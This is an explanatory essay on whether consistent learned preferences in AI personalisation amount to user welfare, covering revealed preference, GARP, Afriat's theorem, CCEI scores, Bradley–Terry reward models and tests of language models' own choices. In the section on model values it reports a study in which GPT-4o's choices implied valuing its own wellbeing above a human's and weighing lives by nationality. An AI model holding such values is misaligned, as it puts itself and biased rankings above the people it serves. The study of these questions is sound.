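# Can coherent learned preferences stand in for user welfare in AI personalisation?

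## The claim to be judged and the ideas it rests on

AI personalisation adapts an AI system's outputs to an individual user on the basis of learned preferences. Learned preferences are a ranking or scoring of options that the system fits to the user's past choices, ratings or words. For example, a video service orders its catalogue differently for two subscribers, and a language-model assistant gives one person terse answers and another person long ones. Whether the fit is accurate is a separate question from whether the result is good for the user. It is easy to conflate the two by reasoning that, because the system has learned consistent preferences for a user, satisfying those preferences benefits the user.

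In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a more general form of the idea, which they call preference matching. On this view, aligning a system with one person means making it act to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. They reject this thesis, which they consider one of four that dominate AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. The narrower claim about consistency and benefit needs separate examination, because its premise is something a developer can check while its conclusion is about how a person's life goes.

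### Four steps

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. From choices to a coherent ranking: the user's choices fit a single ordering of the options, with no cycles such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.
2. From the ranking to this user's preferences: the ordering matches what this particular person prefers.
3. From preferences to welfare: getting what she prefers makes her life go better for her.
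4. From welfare to authority: the fact that an output would benefit her entitles the system, or the company behind it, to select it on her behalf.

Each step can fail separately. Choices that run in a circle yield no ranking. Two people who share an account can leave a consistently ordered record that matches neither person's preferences. Even a single user's ranking can mislead. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) mentions a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit. A model that treats human choices as optimal apart from random noise may infer that the smoker truly prefers to smoke.

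Even if the ranking matches her preferences, satisfying them may not be good for her. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that people who reveal a preference may not know that the choice will harm them, may have an addiction, or may discount the future very steeply. People with few opportunities may also have adapted their preferences to what is available to them. And even if satisfying her preferences would benefit her, the question of authority remains open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications on its own. Someone can hold a highly élitist view of what is good for people and still believe that nobody may interfere with another person for her own good.

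If a step in the argument fails, the conclusion is unsupported but may still be true. For example, a service may do its users a great deal of good even if it contains no coherent ranking of preferences.

### Three things that can be coherent

Coherence is the internal consistency of a set of preferences or choices. Coherent preferences can be for anything. In a personalised system, at least three different things can be coherent, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

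The user's own preferences may not be coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, yet she prefers the first cup to the last.

The system's model of the user, by contrast, is usually coherent because of how engineers build it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) notes that preference models usually give each individual a complete ordering of all possible outcomes, independent of context. Any system that gives each item a single number will have such an ordering, because numbers can always be ranked from lowest to highest. Suppose a user picks X over Y in 60 trials out of 100, Y over Z in 60 out of 100, and Z over X in 60 out of 100. Her choices are cyclic, but a standard model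 with one score per item fits them best by giving all three items the same score. The model then has a consistent ranking in which she is indifferent between all three.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) studied the preferences that language models show in their own choices between states of the world. Larger models were more decisive across variations of the same comparison, had fewer cyclic preferences, and made choices that a utility function predicted more accurately. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) repeats the finding but notes that researchers still dispute whether AI systems have values and preferences at all. Either way, the result concerns the model, which could rank outcomes with complete consistency while badly misunderstanding the person using it.

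### Choice, preference and the two meanings of utility

A choice is the option a person picks, and an observer can record it. A preference is a comparative evaluation in which the person ranks one option above another. The preferences in the argument are all-things-considered, meaning they take into account cost, pleasure, duty and whatever else the person cares about.

Choices and preferences are distinct. People have preferences about things they cannot choose between, such as which prize to win in a lottery. Choices also depend on beliefs. A student may choose a degree because she thinks it will lead to the career she wants. If she is wrong, an observer who infers her ranking of careers from her choice of degree will be wrong too. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia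 of Philosophy, economists have largely not gone that far, though they have long inferred preferences from choices, a method known as revealed preference.

Two conditions do most of the work in definitions of coherence. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if, whenever she ranks X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, she ranks X at least as high as Z. For a finite set of options, a ranking that meets both conditions has a numerical representation, a function $u$ such that

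$$u(X) > u(Y) \quad \text{exactly when she prefers } X \text{ to } Y.$$

For purchases under a budget, the corresponding test is the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Economists use numbers called utilities to represent a preference ranking. Only their order has meaning, so utilities of 3 and 1 represent the same ranking as 900 and 899.

Economists also use "utility" to mean a quantity of good, as when they write social welfare as a function $W(u_1, \dots, u_n)$ in which each $u_i$ stands for how well off one person is. The philosopher John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, thinks this double usage has done real damage. A person's preferences maximise her utility by definition if utility is just a representation of those preferences. But if utility means her good, the same statement becomes a substantive claim, that people always prefer what is better for them. Using one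 word for both meanings lets people assume this claim without arguing for it.

Utility is easier to confuse with welfare when it is derived from preferences among gambles. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, she can be represented as maximising the expected value of some function $u$. Any other function that represents her this way has the form $au + b$, with $a$ positive. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so we can meaningfully say that one difference in utility is twice another. This makes $u$ look like a measure of benefit, but treating it as one assumes that $u = aw + b$, where $w$ is her welfare.

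Broome points out that, on that assumption, one unit of benefit for certain would be as good for her as an even chance of two units or none, so risk to her welfare would never count against an option. On its face, this is hard to believe. Utility could instead be a concave function of welfare, rising more slowly as welfare grows, in which case risk to her welfare would be bad for her. Kenneth Arrow made a related point in 1951: an economist could square the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale and describe the same behaviour as maximising the expected square root of the new values. John Harsanyi disagreed and took the numbers to express the importance people attach to their needs and interests. Broome thinks Harsanyi's argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "utility", but grants that he had a much better argument available.

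A recommender's score for a video is a utility only in the sense that it is a number representing a ranking. A clip that scores twice as high as a film may not do the user twice as much good, or any good.

### Three families of welfare theory

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. A gift to charity may be morally good and good for the people who receive it, but that doesn't settle whether it was good for the giver. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, following Derek Parfit's 1984 scheme, although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification.

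Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham thought the value of a pleasure depended on its intensity and duration. This implies that an oyster with very faint pleasures would, if it lived long enough, be better off than a fulfilled human who lives to eighty. J. S. Mill tried to avoid this result by ranking some pleasures above others in quality. Robert Nozick raised a better-known objection to hedonism by imagining a machine that could give someone any experience she liked, such as that of writing a great novel. Many people think that a life plugged into it would lack something. Hedonists can answer that such intuitions may be useful for producing pleasure, and so are weak evidence about what welfare is. On a hedonist view, a user's preferences matter for her welfare only through their connection with how she feels.

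Preference satisfaction theorists hold that people are well off, in the words of *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025), "to the extent that their own preferences are satisfied". The view owes much of its standing to economics, since choices are easier to measure than feelings. The simplest version counts whatever a person wants now, which implies that a furious teenager who wants to shoot himself to spite his mother would be better off doing so. Adding up satisfied desires over a whole life can avoid that result, but it creates another problem. Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for it every morning, and on this version each satisfied craving is a gain. Giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life solves the drug problem, but it still implies that a monk raised in a monastery is best off staying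 there, even if he chooses to stay because he has no conception of anything else. Many theorists therefore require preferences to be informed. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and still wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her. Others object that the whole approach mistakes the order of explanation, since people want things because they think them good.

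Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Some explain the list in terms of human nature, while others think each item simply makes a life better in its own way. Critics call the view elitist. One reply is a hybrid theory, on which a listed item benefits a person only if she also enjoys or wants it. Gabriel considers a person's objective interests as a possible target for AI, and mentions health, security, education, autonomy and social relationships. Gabriel also thinks that disagreement about the core of well-being is fairly narrow.

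Even on a preference satisfaction theory, where the step from preferences to welfare looks safest, it is not automatic. Few philosophers defend the version on which satisfying any preference counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces another difficulty to Amartya Sen. People's choices reflect their concern for others, their views about justice and their loyalty to traditions. If "preference" covers everything that moves a person to choose, some satisfied preferences will have little to do with how her own life goes. Restricting the word to her concern for herself avoids this problem, but then her choices no longer reveal her preferences directly. Hausman, who mostly defends the way economists use preferences, rejects both defining welfare by preferences and defining preferences by choices. That leaves room for the weaker view that preferences are evidence of welfare under certain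 conditions.

These differences would affect what a product optimises. Lyngs and colleagues wrote about a fictional meeting in which technology executives look for one metric to optimise. One proposes engagement (measured use, such as clicks and watch time), corrected by occasionally asking users how far they are doing what they most want to do. Another wants to minimise the regret users report when they look back on their activity. A colleague would also consider scoring users' circumstances against what a philosophy, religion or body of expert opinion holds to make a good life. An entirely consistent user record could still score well on one of these metrics and badly on another.

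### Where the preference data come from

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that many papers on recommender systems treat recommendation as the problem of showing people the items they are most likely to engage with, and assume that these are the items people find most rewarding. Some systems also ask users directly, through ratings or side-by-side comparisons, but the answers change with the wording and timing of the question.

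For language-model assistants, comparisons are the usual raw material. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare candidate answers, the developer fits a reward model that gives each answer a number, and training then pushes the assistant towards answers with high numbers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the comparisons without a separate reward model. A common assumption in this work is that people choose noisily but sensibly, so that the probability of a choice $c$ rises with its expected utility:

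$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big)$$

At $\beta = 0$ the choices are random, and as $\beta$ grows the person picks the best option more and more reliably.

Developers typically pool such comparisons from many people. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises current fine-tuning methods for treating preferences as homogeneous and static. A pooled reward model doesn't describe any particular user, so a personalised assistant also needs that user's own ratings, corrections or messages from earlier conversations. *Full-Stack Alignment* objects that preference models indiscriminately bundle people's values with other signals. An individual's records are mixed too, since a click can come from considered interest, habit or boredom.

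### One user, two options

Each time a hypothetical user opens a video service, it offers her a documentary (A) or a series of short clips (B) and logs which one she picks and when.

| Time of day | Choices logged | Documentary (A) | Short clips (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early evening | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Late night | 100 | 10 | 90 |

She chooses the documentary 80% of the time in the early evening and 10% of the time late at night. Both options are available every time, and neither changes between evening and night. The log contains no ratings and no statement from her about which habit she would rather keep.

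## Testing whether choices are coherent, and what a pass shows

The log of the user who watches documentaries in the early evening and short clips late at night contains too little for a serious test of coherence. It has only two options, so it can't contain a cycle of three, and neither option has a price. Economists learn more from a person's choices by giving her a budget and changing the prices. Each purchase then gives information about every bundle she could have afforded but didn't buy.

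### From budget choices to a score

Suppose an experimenter records a person's purchases. In purchase $t$ she faces prices $p_t$ and buys the bundle $x_t$, paying $p_t \cdot x_t$. If another bundle $x_s$ would have cost no more at those prices, by buying $x_t$ she directly reveals that she ranks $x_t$ at least as high as $x_s$. If $x_s$ would have cost strictly less, she reveals that she ranks $x_t$ strictly higher, because she could have bought $x_s$ and had money left for more of something.

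The experimenter then joins the direct comparisons into chains. If she bought $x_1$ when she could afford $x_2$, and $x_2$ when she could afford $x_3$, then $x_1$ ranks at least as high as $x_3$, even if she never had to choose between those two. Write $x_t \mathrel{R} x_s$ when a chain of any length leads from $x_t$ to $x_s$. GARP, the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference, forbids a chain that runs into a strict comparison going the other way:

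$$\text{if } x_t \mathrel{R} x_s, \quad \text{then } p_s \cdot x_t \ge p_s \cdot x_s.$$

If her choices rank $x_t$ at least as high as $x_s$, then $x_t$ can't have been cheaper than $x_s$ when she bought $x_s$.

Two hypothetical shoppers, Ana and Ben, each have 9 tokens to spend on two goods, and each shops twice.

| Shopper | Prices that day | Bundle bought | Cost at prices (1, 2) | Cost at prices (2, 1) |
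|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 2) | (1, 4) | 9 | 6 |
| Ana | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | 6 | 9 |
| Ben | (1, 2) | (5, 2) | 9 | 12 |
| Ben | (2, 1) | (2, 5) | 12 | 9 |

Ana buys (1, 4) on a day when (4, 1) would have cost her only 6, which reveals a strict preference for (1, 4). At the other prices she buys (4, 1) when (1, 4) would have cost only 6, which reveals the opposite preference, so her choices fail GARP. On each of Ben's trips, the bundle he bought on the other trip would have cost 12, which he couldn't afford. Neither purchase shows how he ranks the two bundles, so he passes because his choices reveal no preferences that could conflict.

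GARP matters because of a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, states it as an equivalence. For any finite set of budget choices,

1. the choices satisfy GARP if and only if
2. there is a continuous, monotone, concave utility function $U$ such that every bundle the person bought has the highest $U$ of all the bundles she could afford at the time.

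As expected, somebody who maximises such a function won't contradict herself. The converse is more important. If her choices pass, some function accounts for all of them, so no further test of the same data can show that she isn't maximising something. Without the requirement that $U$ rise with quantity, the theorem would be trivial, because somebody who was indifferent between all bundles could buy anything and still be maximising.

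The proof runs through a set of inequalities that anyone can check by hand in a small case. The choices pass exactly when there are numbers $u_t$ and $\lambda_t > 0$, one pair for each purchase, with

$$u_s - u_t \le \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t) \quad \text{for all } s, t.$$

For Ana this gives $u_2 - u_1 \le -3\lambda_1$ and $u_1 - u_2 \le -3\lambda_2$. Adding the two inequalities gives $0 \le -3(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is impossible. For Ben the right-hand sides are $+3\lambda_1$ and $+3\lambda_2$, so $u_1 = u_2 = 0$ and $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$ satisfy both inequalities. The function $U(a, b) = \min(a + 2b,\ 2a + b)$ then accounts for both of his trips.

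A pass-or-fail test treats small and large inconsistencies alike, so Afriat also proposed a score, the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI). It ignores comparisons in which the rejected bundle was only slightly cheaper. At a level $e$ between 0 and 1, a purchase of $x_t$ counts as evidence against $x_s$ only if $p_t \cdot x_s \le e \, (p_t \cdot x_t)$. The CCEI is the largest $e$ at which the remaining comparisons contain no contradiction. Ana's two comparisons both remain when $6 \le 9e$, or when $e$ is at least 2/3. Above that level they contradict each other, and below it neither counts, so her CCEI is 2/3. On the usual reading, this means she could have done as well by her own preferences with up to a third less money. Ben's CCEI is 1.

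A known flaw of the index is that it can equal 1 even when choices violate GARP. Suppose Ana buys (1, 4) at prices (1, 2), as before, and then buys (5, 2) at prices (2, 1) with a budget of 12. On the first day (5, 2) would have cost exactly the 9 she spent, so she ranks (1, 4) at least as high. On the second day (1, 4) would have cost only 6, so she strictly prefers (5, 2), which violates GARP. But any $e$ below 1, however close, removes the first comparison, so the CCEI is 1. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if the experimenter draws prices independently from continuous distributions and the shopper always spends the whole budget.

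A failure doesn't prove that anything is wrong with the chooser either. Ana may have been buying for a guest on the second day. Amartya Sen objected that purely internal tests of consistency leave out what the person is trying to do.

### What a pass leaves open

If the first good is hours of tutoring and the second is hours of slot-machine play, Ben buys five hours of tutoring and two of slot-machine play on one trip, then two hours of tutoring and five of slot-machine play on the next. If the names were swapped, his purchases would swap too, but he would still pass because the calculation uses only prices and quantities.

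More lopsided shoppers also pass. Someone who always spends all 9 tokens on tutoring buys (9, 0) and then (4.5, 0), while someone who always spends them all on slot machines buys (0, 4.5) and then (0, 9). Each has a CCEI of 1, and a simple utility function accounts for each one's choices: hours of tutoring for the first, hours on the machines for the second. The test won't detect whether the second person is gambling away money he needs for rent.

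A plain ranking of separate options shows even more clearly that passing the test doesn't depend on which options the user prefers. If a user ranks documentaries above news and news above short clips, the reverse ranking, with clips first and documentaries last, is also transitive, because reversing every preference in a ranking without cycles can't create a cycle. So a recommender that had learned a user's ranking backwards would pass the same transitivity test as one that had learned it perfectly.

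Even if a person has sensible preferences, passing the test does not identify them. Ben's inequalities hold with $u_1 = u_2 = 0$, with $u_1 = 2$ and $u_2 = 0$, and with $u_1 = 0$ and $u_2 = 2$. So he could prefer the bundle rich in tutoring, prefer the other one, or not care, and his two purchases would fit each case. Afriat's theorem guarantees that at least one suitable utility function exists, but there are usually very many. Identifying which one describes this user takes more data or more assumptions.

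Choices may pass the test even if no preference produced them. Suppose someone avoids weighing the options by always spending half the budget on each good. With a budget of 9, this rule gives (4.5, 2.25) at prices (1, 2) and (2.25, 4.5) at prices (2, 1). These choices satisfy GARP, as would the rule's choices at any other prices, because maximising $U(a, b) = ab$ gives the same split.

Small tests are also easy to pass by luck. A shopper who picks a random point on each of Ana's two budget lines fails only if each bundle lies in the third of its line that would have been affordable on the other day. The chance of that is 1/9, so she passes eight times out of nine. If the relative price of the goods never changed, the budget lines would never cross, and everybody who spent the whole budget would pass. A high score is therefore informative only when compared with what random choices would score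 on the same budgets.

### Tests of language models

Researchers have run tests of this kind on language models, partly because a model can answer thousands of questions, more than any human subject would. These tests measure the model's own choices. They are relevant to personalisation mainly when the assistant decides something for the user and fills in what she left unsaid.

The best-known early test is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-3.5-Turbo. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) told the model to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between two commodities at 25 randomly drawn pairs of prices. They did this in four separate domains, where the commodities were risky assets, payments now or a month later, payments to oneself or a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They repeated the test 100 times in each domain,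 for 10,000 decisions in total, and 347 people from a representative US sample took part in a parallel experiment. The model's average CCEI, according to Andrews, was above 0.997 in every domain, and it scored higher than the human subjects.

In the same experiment, that score also depended on how the choices were presented. When Chen and colleagues stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, consistency dropped significantly, even though the budgets stayed the same. It also dropped when the model had to pick from eleven listed bundles. Andrews adds that a test with two goods and a limited number of budgets is fairly forgiving, though it had enough power for that study's purposes.

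Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, chose a task closer to what a financial assistant might do. They offered twelve models pairs of portfolios from a grid of 170 and asked for a single-letter reply. Each portfolio was described by its expected return and its standard deviation (how widely the returns vary). Many language models favour an option because of its position in the list, so they presented each pair twice with the labels swapped and, for most of the tests, averaged the answers to cancel this bias.

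After that correction, the models' choices looked consistent. All twelve models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk to one that was worse on both. When a model ranked one portfolio above a second and the second above a third, it nearly always ranked the first above the third. Four models did so every time. The lowest score in the results table is 0.857, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, although the accompanying text gives the bottom of the range as 0.957. A model answering at random would have scored about 0.5.

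The models did badly on two other tests. The first offered two identical portfolios labelled with different letters. An unbiased chooser would pick each letter half the time and score 1, while one that always picked the same letter would score 0. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless in itself, since either letter leads to the same portfolio. The second test added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the first two, which should not change the odds between those two. On an index where 1 means no change, the models ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 (8B) down to 0.122 for Gemma 4. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 means that the odds shifted by a factor of about 15. Overall, the order of a model's preferences was fairly stable but their strength was not, which is a problem for reading the size of a score as an amount of benefit.

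All twelve models were averse to risk, but not equally. Buchanan and Foster estimated a parameter $\beta$ for each of them in the utility function

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2),$$

where $\mu$ is expected return and $\sigma$ is standard deviation. Take a safe portfolio with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one with 10% and 35%. The model is indifferent at $\beta = 5/1200$, or about 0.0042. Qwen 3 (8B), with an estimate of 0.0031, should take the risky portfolio, and Ministral 3 (8B), with 0.0114, the safe one. Both had transitivity scores above 0.95. A retired user who depends on her savings and a young one with a secure income might reasonably want different answers here, and the transitivity scores don't help either of them choose a model.

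A model's risk attitude is also not fixed. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two targets, one almost risk-neutral ($\beta = 0.0001$) and one more cautious ($\beta = 0.0045$), and report that its choices closely matched them. The two targets are equally coherent as utility functions, but they lead to opposite portfolio choices in the example above.

### How coherent are the models' values?

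Portfolios have only two attributes, but *Utility Engineering* used 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. It had 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models choose between pairs of these, in both orders and over repeated samples. It then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. Cycles became rarer as models grew, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

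The same paper illustrates why such a result doesn't show that a model's values are good. It uses the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates, meaning how much of one thing a model would give up for another. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These rates could be calculated only because the choices were coherent enough.

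Later evidence on whether models' preferences are coherent is mixed. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives (2026)*, a single utility ranking predicted seven newer models' held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes (2026)* found that a model ranks countries in a different order depending on the setting in which it is deployed. *AI Revealed Preferences (2026)* objects that *Utility Engineering* relied on models' stated preferences about abstract or unrealistic outcomes, such as receiving a kayak. It also cites an experiment in which Zhou and Ackerman tried to improve models' performance by using their preferences and found no reliable effect.

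*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) presents the most detailed challenge. It argues that some utility function will always fit a fixed set of choices, so the better test is whether the preferences extend sensibly to new cases. A model that prefers A to B, and an improved version A+ to A, should prefer A+ to B. If it picks B over A+, its preferences are circular.

They took outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* set and built "ladders" of seven versions, each with more of whatever made the outcome worth choosing. One can imagine a ladder about a threatened species that runs from a vague promise of protection to full protection with enforcement. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the versions, people reviewed them, and GPT-5.5 served as judge in a further audit that left 100 ladders. Each version then competed against 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times each. For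 each ladder and each outside statement this gives seven win rates, and the model passes if they never fall as the versions improve:

$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \cdots \le p_7.$$

Across 16 model configurations, the pass rate averaged 59.5% and ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. The models clearly understood the ladders, since when they compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But their choices against outside statements often contradicted those direct comparisons. Larger models didn't reliably do better. With reasoning switched off, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Switching reasoning on raised all three pass rates by between 17 and 33 percentage points, but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

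The pass rate is a harsh measure because a single small dip fails a curve that otherwise rises steadily. Most curves did rise, with the closest never-falling curve explaining 93% of the variation on average. But the measure is also lenient, because a completely flat curve passes even though it means the model's choices did not respond to the improvements. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but its average curve was notably flat, and it showed a statistically reliable upward trend in only 58% of cases, the lowest share of any configuration. The ranking of models by coherence is therefore less secure than the broader finding that choices can fit a utility function well and still contain many contradictions once someone varies the options.

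*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences (2026)* tests whether the contradictions are only noise around a single underlying ranking. If a model picks X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 70% of the time, then under the simplest assumptions about noise it should pick X over Z at least 70% of the time, since X and Z are further apart in the ranking. If it picks X over Z only 60% of the time, its majority choices are still transitive, but one ranking with uniform noise can't explain them. The researchers found significant violations of this kind in every model and dataset they tried.

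That result doesn't rule out every single-ranking account. *Utility Engineering* let the amount of noise differ between outcomes, and a model like that can violate the condition while keeping one average ranking. If choices involving Z are especially erratic, X may beat Y almost always but beat Z only slightly more than half the time. So the disagreement over how coherent language models are is partly about which kinds of noise should count as incoherence.

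### Training for coherence

If coherence can be measured, a developer can also train for it. Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposes using Afriat's theorem and two related results to do this. The developer generates artificial shopping problems, has the model spend a budget in each, calculates the CCEI of its choices, and uses $1 - \text{CCEI}$ as a penalty in training. The penalty also counts contradictions that arise when rewording a problem changes the model's answer. The model should keep one role throughout a batch, because a cautious forecaster and a grocery shopper have no obvious reason to agree.

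A related theorem by Bruno de Finetti covers beliefs. It shows that a set of probabilities avoids guaranteed betting losses if and only if it fits some proper probability measure. For example, a model that assigns 60% to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain would pay 1.20 for a pair of tickets that together return exactly 1. A theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito covers beliefs and preferences together. Just as Afriat's theorem gives a test for shopping choices, theirs gives a test of whether one set of beliefs and one concave utility function can explain all of a set of investment choices under uncertainty.

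The proposal is attractive to developers because it needs only the model's own responses, with no human feedback or correct answers. But a training signal drawn only from those responses contains no information about the user, so it can push the system towards some consistent objective but not towards what is good for her. Andrews's theorems don't establish which objective the system will end up with.

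Andrews lists "Coherence is not enough" as the first limitation in his conclusion, explaining that a model may satisfy every axiom while its probabilities and utilities are arbitrary. He wants the penalties to complement other training signals rather than replace them. He cites some evidence that they could be useful in that role. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) fine-tuned a forecasting model on artificial data that satisfied GARP and substantially improved its predictions of consumer choices. Predicting more accurately what people will buy helps with the early steps of the argument from choices to benefit, but a service still has to show that buying those things does people good.

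### Money pumps

The traditional argument that incoherent preferences are bad for a person is that others can exploit them. Suppose she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a small fee to swap what she has for something she prefers. She starts with A. A trader offers her C for a dollar, and she accepts because she prefers C to A. He then offers her B for another dollar, and A for a third. She now has A again but is three dollars poorer, and he can repeat the trades. If coherent preferences protect people from this, coherence seems to serve their interests.

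In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig searched the literature for evidence of people being continually exploited through intransitive choices among three or more options. They found 107 articles, none of which demonstrated this.

A second literature search covered preference reversals, where a person's ranking depends on how the experimenter asks for it. Someone might choose lottery ticket A over ticket B, but price A at $3 and B at $5. A trader can sell her B for $5, swap it for A, which she prefers, and buy A back for $3, leaving her $2 down with no ticket. Of 1,036 articles, only four tested whether people who reversed their preferences lost money. In those four experiments, people learned fast or at least lost less. In one, the rate of reversals started at 33%, halved after three rounds of such trading, and fell below 5% after the ninth.

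This is good evidence that ordinary people don't let a trader keep taking their money, but weaker evidence that incoherence costs them nothing. There were only four experiments, and the participants lost money before they learned. Where nobody openly exploits the reversals, people may not learn to avoid them, and one experiment with real money found no decline in reversals over six rounds.

The reply also relies on a human ability to notice and stop. A software agent that shops or trades for a user may lack that ability, especially if it starts every session afresh. Andrews cites work by Chadwick and colleagues (2025), who observe that money pumps can directly exploit intransitive rankings in language models. Buchanan and Foster make the same point about agents, and add that the person who delegated the decision bears the loss. This is a good reason to want coherence in an assistant that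 handles money, but coherence protects against only one kind of loss. The gambler who puts every token into the slot machines loses his money even though his preferences are perfectly transitive.

### Do coherent people do better?

Coherence may at least be a sign that a person's life is going well. Chen and colleagues cite research that proposes consistency scores as a measure of decision-making quality and links them to occupation, income and wealth. The study people usually have in mind is a 2014 paper by Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman, which related CCEI scores to household wealth.

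Arkes and colleagues doubt that coherence deserves this standing. They contrast it with correspondence, which is how well judgements and choices fit the world, as shown by a person's health, wealth or accuracy, for example. Someone who thinks there is a 99% chance that HIV doesn't cause AIDS and a 1% chance that it does has coherent beliefs, because the probabilities add up to 100%. Someone who thinks there is a 99.9% chance that it does and a 1% chance that it doesn't has incoherent beliefs, but is much closer to the truth and much more likely to take the right medicine. They cite an estimate that about 330,000 people died because the South African government, which held beliefs like the first person's, delayed treatment.

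Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2010), in *Does consistency predict accuracy of beliefs?*, found something similar among economists, who ought to be good at consistency. They surveyed people at the 2006 meeting of the American Economic Association about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. Bayes' rule restricts which pairs of conditional beliefs fit together, such as the chance of cancer given a positive test and the chance of a positive test given cancer, and they measured how far each person's answers departed from that restriction. Economists with inconsistent beliefs tended to be more accurate than average, and the consistent ones were substantially less accurate. They found no evidence that inconsistency caused economic losses.

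A single survey of one profession about one medical test can't establish a general rule, and it concerns beliefs, whereas GARP concerns preferences. The relationship can also go the other way. Andrews cites an experiment by Paleka and colleagues (2025) in which the more consistent language models were also the more accurate forecasters. Consistency seems to go with accuracy in some settings but not others, roughly as one would expect of a property that doesn't depend on the facts.

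Even if the correlation between CCEI and wealth is large and robust, it could have several explanations. Schooling may improve both a person's arithmetic and her income. Wealth may pay for schooling, or give a person the peace of mind to concentrate on an experimenter's 25 questions. Or consistent choosers may waste less and so end up richer. Only the last explanation makes coherence a cause of wealth, and even then coherence would be valuable for what it helps a person get, as good eyesight is.

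If coherence is part of welfare, it should make a person's life better even if nothing else changes. Imagine two sisters with the same savings, health, friendships and pleasures. One sister's grocery receipts satisfy GARP, while the other's contain a few contradictions that have done her no harm. It is hard to believe that the first sister is better off. A preference satisfaction theorist might answer that coherence matters because no option best satisfies circular preferences. That may be right, but it makes coherence a condition for applying the theory, and the benefit still comes from getting what one prefers.

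The correlation would be of little use to a personalisation company in any case, because it concerns people who choose consistently themselves. Software that ranks a user's options without cycles doesn't make the user richer or better at choosing.

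## Learning one user's preferences from behaviour

A recommender has to turn a user's choices into scores before it can rank her options. The standard method is the 1952 Bradley–Terry model, which developers now use to train reward models for language-model assistants. It uses choices in which the user sees two options and picks one.

### From choices to scores

The model gives each option $i$ a score $s_i$ and assumes that the chance of her picking $i$ over $j$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

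$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Two options with equal scores should each win half the time. An option that scores 1 point higher than the other should win 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher should win 88% of the time. Rearranging the formula shows that the gap in scores is the logarithm of the odds, so if she picks a documentary over the news 60 times out of 100, the gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

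With three or more options, the software searches for the scores that make the whole record of choices most probable. At those scores, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so small cases are easy to check by hand.

The earlier user whose choices run in a circle picks A over B, B over C and C over A in 60 out of 100 comparisons each. Each option therefore wins 60 comparisons against one alternative and 40 against the other, for a total of 100 out of 200. Equal scores predict exactly 100 wins for each option, so the fitted model gives all three the same score. It then predicts an even split for every pair, although she splits every pair 60 to 40.

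No set of scores could reproduce her choices exactly. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that an exact fit exists only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle. Here the three log odds are about 0.41 each and add up to about 1.22. The software still returns the set of scores that fits her choices best, even when that fit is poor.

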